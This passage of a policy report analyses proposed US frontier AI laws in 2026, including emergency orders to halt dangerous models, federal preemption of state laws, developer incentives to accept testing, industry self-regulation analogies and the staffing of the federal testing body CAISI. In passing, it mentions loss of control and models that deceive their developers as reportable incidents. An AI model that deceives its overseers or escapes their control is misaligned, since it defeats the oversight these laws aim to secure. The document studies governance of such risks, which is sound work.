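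| Sources of the harm | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; loss of control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| How close the harm must be | Present or impending | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Proof needed at first | The secretary's preliminary determination | A detailed case that persuades the judge |
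| Role of the court | Reviews the final order, with deference to the secretary | Decides before any stop, without deference |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate. An order can cover training and internal use as well as release. By default, it also applies to new models trained largely on the dangerous model's outputs, so the developer can't avoid it by releasing a copy under a new name. Defying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can lead to 10 years in prison.

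The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the secretary also decides the outcome. The bill bars ordinary court review until the order becomes final, which can take up to 45 days. A judge may then overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer could challenge the law as unconstitutional sooner. If releasing a model counts as speech, this delay may be the bill's weakest point, because the Supreme Court's *Freedman* safeguards require a prompt decision by a judge.

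Anthropic's draft has the opposite problem. Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own case to a judge, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model. The draft protects developers well against an official with a grudge, but a judge would have to master difficult technical evidence within days.

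CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though still weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A compromise between the two would let the secretary order a short hold, perhaps two weeks, and require a judge's approval to extend it. This would let the government act fast in an emergency but prevent any official from keeping a model off the market for long without convincing a court.

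Both proposals would also take away powers that officials might try to use today. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some directives like the one on Fable 5. But the clause might not apply if the Commerce Department acted for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

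The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

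The bill would probably not have covered the breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill applies to incidents outside structured testing, and to systems that a company offers to others. Its requirement for a working off switch is still worth having, because an order to stop is useless if the developer can't carry it out.

### A dangerous model ten days before release

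Suppose a very large developer plans to release a hosted model on day 10. On day 0, an outside evaluator finishes an assessment and concludes that the model can help amateurs shut down hospital networks in several cities. The evaluator judges the risk imminent and large enough to meet the thresholds in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. On day 5, the Commerce Department is ready to act on the warning.

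| Day | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier identifies an imminent risk. | The evaluator identifies an imminent risk. | The finding comes from a test, so the company has no incident to report. |
| 3 | The verifier's deadline for alerting the commerce secretary | The evaluator's deadline for alerting the department | No change |
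| 5 | The secretary issues a provisional order, and release becomes unlawful. | The department asks a judge to stop the model. | No change |
| 10 | The model stays off the market. | The developer can release the model unless the judge has already ruled against it. | The developer releases the model. |
| 15 | The developer's last day to request a hearing | The judge may still be considering the evidence while customers use the model. | Criminals use the model to attack hospitals. |
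| 30 | The hearing may still be under way. | The same, unless the judge has ruled | If the system is covered, its operator's report is due, and Homeland Security can order a shutdown. |
| 45 | The secretary's deadline for deciding the result of a hearing requested on day 15 | The same | Any shutdown order continues to apply. |
| 50 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it. | The same | The same |

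A final order issued on day 46 lasts until day 136, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can sue as soon as the final order is issued, and the court must set a timetable within 10 days. If the developer fixes the fault before the order expires, it can ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

The FRONTIER Act stops the model in this example only because the secretary acts. If the secretary waits until day 11, the developer can lawfully release the model. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release it whatever CAISI had found. The Kill Switch Act might not apply even after the attack, because it covers a system only if an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from that year unless regulators count its predecessors' revenue.

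The example also assumes that an outside evaluator found the danger. If the developer's own staff had found it, the FRONTIER Act would not clearly require the developer to warn anyone before release. A worrying test result isn't on the bill's list of incidents, and the developer can publish its risk assessment on release day. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to report within 72 hours any test result that crosses a danger threshold in their own safety framework.

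### Whether federal law should override state law

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused the most opposition to these bills. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that draft would have overridden state laws on how AI models are built, with an override that expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

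The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower but permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They could still pass laws on child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

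Obernolte and Trahan want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so separate audits for 50 states would cost a lot and add little safety. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed the useful test that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

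The FRONTIER Act passes that test on incident reports. Developers would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, whereas the state laws require a report only after death or injury. The June draft had also dropped the requirement of actual harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that it left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill includes them. States would lose the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations.

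The bill does worse on timing. Its preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish the federal safety framework and hire an auditor. They wouldn't have to hire a verifier until even later, a year after the under secretary licensed a firm with room for clients. During the first year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework rules even though the federal ones hadn't begun. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of the same gap in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

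Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor. The revision she summarised on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast, though no bill text had appeared by 26 November. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise a floor. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, Hashim reports.

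A federal floor would let California or New York respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, but developers would have to duplicate some work. The duplication looks modest for now because only a few states have frontier laws, and they have largely copied one another.

### Prospects in the Congress that sits from January 2027

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December, as Saxena reported. Lieu wanted his Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January.

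The new Democratic majorities will favour stronger bills. Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders come from both parties, according to Lau and colleagues. Rivalry between committees could still slow the bills down. The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees might have had to consider it, so its drafters split it up. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction.

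In September, Cruz and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The company would be able to challenge the decision in court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and it would override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

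Preemption may decide whether any of this becomes law. According to LawAI, Bullock's institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan, who said that Mythos's cyber capabilities had moved her. Democrats now have less reason to accept such a deal, but they still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. They have also won full control of six more state governments, which could pass their own frontier AI laws. As more states do so, developers will have a stronger desire for a single national rule and may concede more to get it.

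Incident reports and outside audits look most likely to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the conference where Obernolte spoke that disclosure, transparency and audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Anthropic and OpenAI both propose them, though they differ on whether the government should be able to stop a model. A power to block is harder to pass because its supporters still have to agree on who would use it and how soon a judge would get involved.

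### Scores on the six functions

| Function | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Partial | The FRONTIER Act requires fast reports of incidents and regular reports on internal use, but a developer can disclose a new model's test results on release day. The SAFE AI outline would bring officials in earlier. |
| Access | Strong on paper | Verifiers, CAISI or government evaluators could examine models and records by right. The FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee a test before each release. |
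| Standard | Partial | Emergency powers have numerical harm thresholds, but no agreed test shows when a model crosses them. |
| Hold | Partial | The FRONTIER Act allows a fast order, but only for an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft needs a judge to rule in time, and OpenAI's plan allows no hold. |
| Recall | Strong for hosted models; none for published weights | The FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts let officials shut down a model in use. Neither can retrieve copies that others have downloaded. |
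| Coverage | Partial | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can reach any frontier developer, but its verification duty applies only to the largest. |

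## How to make cooperation worth a developer's while

Both the power to block a release and a voluntary testing agreement depend on what the developer expects to gain or lose by cooperating. If the developer hides the test result that would justify blocking a release, the power to block it is of little use. A voluntary agreement achieves even less when the developer signs it but doesn't hand over the model until the night before launch.

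### Gains and losses

| Gain | Why the developer values it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Government specialists find faults before attackers do, sometimes using classified knowledge | Private testers can provide much of the same help |
| Government contracts | An agency can refuse to buy untested models | Contracts matter little to a company that sells mostly to private customers |
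| Reputation | Customers and staff know that outsiders have examined the model | If the results are secret, nobody can tell a thorough test from a token one |
| Protection from liability | An audit can help the company defend itself in court, as California's SB 813 allows | A court can still find the company liable |
| Avoidance of harsher law | Good behaviour weakens the case for a licence | Developers that refused to cooperate benefit just as much |

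The biggest loss for a developer that cooperates is time, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released. The developer also gives up some secrecy, since any outside tester could leak its product plans or methods.

Test findings can hurt a developer later. If a tester reports that a model can help amateurs attack hospitals, and someone then uses it that way, the victims' lawyers will ask for the report. A developer that never ran the test can claim ignorance. A law could remove that advantage by promising not to fine developers for faults they report and fix before release, and by punishing concealment much more heavily than the fault itself.

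### When waiting pays

Suppose testers ask a developer to hold a model for 30 days. A developer that cares only about money will wait if

**cost of delay < chance of a sanction × size of the sanction**

Suppose a company loses $10 million for each day of delay, so a 30-day wait costs it $300 million. If it doesn't wait, it faces a fine of 3% of its $40 billion worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion. The fine deters the company only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 25% ($300 million divided by $1.2 billion).

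The state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is too little to deter this company. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the fine would equal the cost of only 2.4 hours of delay.

Even a 25% chance is hard to reach, because the regulator has to discover the violation, prove it and impose the full fine. If its chances of success at these steps are 80%, 60% and 50%, its overall chance is 24%, so the company releases the model.

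The easier a violation is to hide, the larger the penalty has to be. Everyone can see a release that breaks an order to wait, but a false statement about a test might never be discovered. If the chance of being caught were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to outweigh a gain of $300 million. At that point personal liability for executives looks more practical than a larger fine.

The rule leaves out several factors. Some customers will buy the model a month later, so the company doesn't lose all of the delayed revenue. Testing may also save it money. If the tests prevent $100 million of expected repairs and lawsuits, the net cost of waiting falls to $200 million, and a chance of about 17% is enough. Sanctions can include lost contracts, an order to withdraw the model or prison for executives. Some companies also wait because the law requires it or because their staff would object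 to a reckless launch.

The rule also ignores harm to everyone else. A release might earn a company $300 million while carrying a 5% chance of $20 billion in damage to other people, an expected loss of $1 billion. That is a bad deal for the public, but the company will still go ahead unless fines or lawsuits make it bear enough of that loss.

### When a rival releases first

Waiting could cost more than $10 million a day if a rival launches during the 30 days, because customers may sign long contracts with the rival and build their products around its model. If the cost were $25 million a day, the same $1.2 billion fine would deter only if the chance of being fined exceeded 62.5%.

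The mere possibility of a rival launching raises the expected cost of waiting. A developer that sees a 50% chance of a rival launching at the start of the wait has an expected cost of $525 million, which raises the necessary chance to about 44%. Developers keep their release dates secret, so each has to guess when the others will launch, and a cautious company may rush because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to launch.

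If every developer has to wait, each loses some sales but doesn't fall behind its competitors. The table therefore uses a lower assumed cost of $4 million a day.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Value of the sanction today | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay | $300 million | $1.2 billion | 25% |
| The fine comes three years later, discounted at 10% a year | $300 million | About $900 million | About 33% |
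| A rival launches at the start of the wait | $750 million | $1.2 billion | 62.5% |
| Every developer has to wait | $120 million | $1.2 billion | 10% |
| Testing starts 20 days earlier, leaving a 10-day delay | $100 million | $1.2 billion | About 8% |

With these numbers, doubling the fine for a company whose rival has launched would lower the necessary chance only to about 31%. A common waiting period or earlier testing would do more, and earlier testing needs no new law.

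### Promises with penalties: the model of Han and colleagues

If penalties are needed, a government must choose between punishing every developer that takes risks and punishing only those that broke a promise to be careful. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to compare the two approaches in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

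In the model, two teams race to finish an AI system and win a large prize. In each round a team can be careful, which costs money, or careless, which costs nothing and speeds it up by a factor of *s*. If they finish together, they share the prize. A careless winner has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so successful strategies spread through a population of 100.

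The prize is so large that everyday profits and the cost of safety barely matter. Two teams split it equally if both are careful or both are careless, but careless teams finish *s* times sooner and lose the prize if there is a disaster, which has probability *r*. Per round of work, the two teams together therefore do better if both are careless when *s*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this holds when the risk of disaster is below about 33%.

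Carelessness spreads well beyond that point, because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of opponents, a careful team averages a quarter of the prize, because it gets half against another careful team and nothing against a careless one. A careless team averages three-quarters of the prize, multiplied by *s*(1 − *r*). Careful teams do better only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if all were careful, but each has an incentive to be careless. Han and colleagues argue that only this middle range needs regulation.

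A blanket penalty on carelessness causes problems because the regulator doesn't know the risk in advance. If the penalty is strong and easy to apply, it also suppresses fast development in the low-risk range, where speed is beneficial in the model. If it is weak, carelessness remains common in part of the middle-risk range.

The alternative lets the two teams promise each other to be careful. The promise binds only if both make it. If a team then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, though the rival may slow itself in the process. A team that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty.

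This worked better at every level of risk. When the risk was low, teams that openly refused prevailed, which is the desirable result in the model. In the lower-middle range, teams that promised and punished cheats prevailed, and at higher risks most teams were careful without promising anything. When punishment was weak, some teams promised and then cheated.

Refusing to promise brought no advantage in the middle range because willing teams became careless when a rival refused. In real life, that would mean a responsible company dropping its precautions because a reckless one wouldn't sign. Han and colleagues report similar safety results for a version in which the willing teams stay careful anyway, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this threat.

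The bigger problem is that in the model, the careless team loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. This is why carelessness can be best for everyone in the model even when the risk of disaster is 30%. If a disaster could kill thousands of outsiders, the range in which speed is beneficial would shrink drastically, and letting developers refuse without penalty would look much worse. The main version also has only two teams, each always careful or always careless, and assumes that the other side will notice any cheating. The results come from calculations and use no data on real companies.

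The model still supports enforced promises, but not the White House Accord or the non-binding memoranda of 2024, since neither punishes a developer that breaks its word. A government could instead offer developers a binding contract to delay an AI model's release for 30 days. An early release would be easy to prove, so in the example above a penalty slightly over $300 million would be enough to deter it. American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the government's actual loss, so Congress would probably have to authorise one. A developer would also want something in return for signing, such as a purchasing contract or limited protection from lawsuits.

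### How well AI companies have kept their promises

The best-documented promises are the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023, with no penalties for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

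The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual scores.

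Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing memoranda. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Reporting capabilities also advertises the models, which makes that promise easy to keep.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its weights well without saying so, and only one commitment, on public reporting, called for publishing anything. The wording was also vague. One commitment included "protecting children", and the researchers gave credit for almost any constructive step. The study therefore can't show how many promises companies broke or whether the promises changed their behaviour, but it does show that outsiders still couldn't tell two years later. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments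 that name the evidence required and make companies report on it, for example after six months.

Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards is a clearer example of a promise that didn't last. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

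Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is different from secretly breaking a promise. The new condition also fits the calculation above, because a developer loses more by waiting when a rival is close. It resembles the strategy of Han's willing teams, which are careful only with rivals that promise the same. Anthropic did later delay training its next model. But the original pledge would have mattered most in a close race, and nobody outside the company could enforce it, so a government shouldn't count a developer's own promise to pause as a hold.

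In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI. He judged that the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories had the weakest institutional design, although they were the arrangement actually in use for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgement.

### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

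The chemical industry's record is longer and easier to measure. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme listed more than 100 management practices. Under an approach that a board member of the association called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress.

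*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had the most to gain from advice and from the cover that membership gave them. If every member displays the same badge, the public can't easily identify the worst polluters. Under an AI accord, the least careful signatory could likewise share the credit for the others' safety work.

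Members also improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so it is safest to conclude only that they found no benefit to members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990, possibly because the programme increased the pressure on companies that had stayed out. The study measured only emissions, so it could have missed improvements in worker safety or emergency planning.

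The association later made the programme stricter. By 2002, the programme's defenders could point to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme. He argued that successful schemes usually have an outside threat that disciplines members and an impartial check on compliance. Responsible Care had started without building in either.

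### INPO: self-policing with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it inspected nuclear plants.

A team of about 20 examined each site every two years. It combined permanent inspectors with staff on loan from the industry, none of whom could come from the utility under inspection. The work took five to six weeks, including two on site. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (which triggered a shutdown). Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

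Poor grades could also cost money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. It also says that INPO once forced out a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damning information to the NRC, which licenses the plants.

The main difference between INPO and Responsible Care is that INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems, and the NRC can order a plant to close. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that nuclear power had fewer companies and less economic competition, which both made cooperation easier.

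| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other utilities | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | All the utilities' chief executives, and the NRC if a problem is serious | A committee of the company's board |
| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | Pressure from peers, higher premiums and action by the NRC | No set penalty |

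INPO's record is good but imperfect. Lochbaum (2008) pointed out that its standards are stricter than the NRC's, so any plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have failed INPO's. He took the long outages at Davis-Besse and other plants as evidence that INPO had not corrected declining performance in time. INPO's supporters would argue that its oversight also pays for itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

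New companies see this differently. Of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. A consultant told Camacho that newcomers haven't experienced the gains in reliability and tend to see joining as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, which its chair justified partly by the industry's own strong safety culture. But regulatory oversight may be one of the reasons self-policing works, so reducing it could make self-policing less effective.

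Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and one accident could discredit them all. That gives the leading developers a reason to police one another, as INPO's members do. But AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators do, and they have no licensing regulator to notify when a member ignores its peers. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the oil spill commission's co-chairman wanted any oil industry version of INPO to be in addition to strong federal regulation. The same condition should apply to AI, because peer oversight depends on a regulator's power to make members listen.

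### Why developers now ask for binding rules

On 30 November 2026, leaders of three frontier developers called for limits within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

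The public-spirited explanation is that these people are frightened by what they are building and would lose too much by slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which is what the calculation predicts a worried developer would say. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. On the day of the appeals, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power.

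The self-interested explanation is that the leaders want rules that they can afford to follow and others can't. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made a similar argument and questioned the independence of the evaluators, reporting that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

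Commercial pressure on the leading developers is growing. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed American models by just over four months. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the site that many of the safety views were "very genuinely held", but that the companies were vulnerable to cheaper rivals as they sought money from stock-market investors. Concern for safety and commercial interest can both motivate the same company, and often the same person.

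The details of companies' policy requests are better evidence than their speeches. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers below high revenue and spending thresholds, which weakens the charge that it wants to burden start-ups. But its draft bill would have overridden some state laws in exchange for a federal standard that Zvi Mowshowitz considered far too weak, as he wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He quoted a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to have become legislative text.

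OpenAI's position has shifted too. In early October, Altman still favoured a "lighter touch" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) concluded that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules. In his November memo, Altman asked for much more regulation, though a limit on superintelligence may have little effect on OpenAI until it gets close to building one.

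As AP noted in December, it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Legislators could find out by asking each company to support specific clauses, such as a fine based on turnover, a right for officials to read unredacted test reports, or a hold that would have applied to the company's own last release. They have reason to ask soon, because a common waiting period appeals to companies that are evenly matched, but a company that falls behind may come to see it as protecting its rivals' lead.

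## How to staff the review and decide what it covers

A regulator's chance of catching a violation depends on whether its staff can test a frontier model and understand the result. Licences and emergency orders depend on the same skills, because the official who signs one needs someone who can tell within weeks whether a model is dangerous.

Skilled reviewers also need decision-makers who listen to them. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the government's directive. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among officials and business leaders who had influence with the president.

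### What the three testing bodies have

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | £66 million | No separate figure for testing models |
| Computing | No public figure | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | EU supercomputers, though its share is unclear |

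The British figures come from AISI itself. Transformer put CAISI's budget at just over a sixth of UK AISI's, a higher share than ABC News reported. Transformer's figure includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended in September 2026.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but many of its staff work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act rather than testing. In 2025 the European Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing dangerous capabilities. These contracts could bring in specialist skills quickly, but the AI Office still needs its own experts to judge the contractors' work.

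Several proposals would give CAISI a larger budget. NIST requested $27 million and 34 new posts for fiscal year 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

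Representative Obernolte tried to put the $100 million into the committee's bill, then withdrew his amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House procedural rule that limited the bill to $20 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated from the bottom up that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its job and $84 million to carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. That plan includes work on standards and foreign competition, so the estimate doesn't show what a compulsory review would cost.

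### How many reviewers a compulsory review needs

Suppose developers release 30 models a year that need review. Each review takes six weeks and occupies 12 reviewers. The average number of reviews under way at once is

**30 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 3.5**

If each review takes 12 people, the regulator needs about 42 reviewers. If the law also covers internal use and this triples the number of cases to 90, about 10.4 reviews are under way at once and the regulator needs about 125 reviewers.

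These averages leave no spare capacity for busy periods. If releases arrive at random, more than four reviews will be under way about 27% of the time, so a regulator with four teams will often have a queue. It needs six teams to avoid a queue about 94% of the time. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, since developers respond to each other's launches.

IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year all-in, then adds money for overheads, contractors and computing. Its method gives about $454,000 per reviewer.

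| Staffing level | Reviewers for 30 cases | Yearly cost | Reviewers for 90 cases | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average load | 42 | $19 million | 125 | $57 million |
| No queue about 94% of the time | 72 | $33 million | 180 | $82 million |

These figures exclude the cost of developing evaluations and standards, which IFP puts at another $24.6 million a year. On these assumptions, $100 million is about the right budget for a regulator that covers internal use, while $20 million would barely pay for reviewing the average load of releases and leave almost nothing for new tests.

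Screening models first could reduce the number of reviewers needed. If four people spent two weeks on each of the 30 models and sent only the 10 most worrying to a full review, the regulator would need about 18 reviewers instead of 42. This approach depends on the quick check correctly identifying those 10 models.

CAISI is far from any of these numbers. NIST's request set a target of eight published evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. CAISI also does evaluations that it doesn't publish. But 29 of the 34 new posts are technical, which is enough for two teams of 12 with five people left over. Only two of the job titles mention cyber offence, and none mentions biology.

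### Hiring people and protecting their judgement

The new NIST posts would pay at most $169,279 a year. IFP thinks that a typical technical employee needs about $195,000 and that senior researchers need more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". OpenAI has proposed special hiring rules like those Congress created for its semiconductor programme. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such rules would speed up hiring but wouldn't close the pay gap.

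Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer, and many will go back to one. By the time *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law by Singer and colleagues, appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest wrongdoing, but a regulator that hires from the same small pool needs rules on when staff must recuse themselves and how soon they may join a company they have reviewed.

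Excluding former company staff altogether would be worse. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer reported that he was removed partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still running CAISI as acting director.

The White House was also planning to take closer control of CAISI. In October it intended to move three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That complaint is fair, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the Fable decision. Being closer to the president could also bring more money. But critics told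 the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked.

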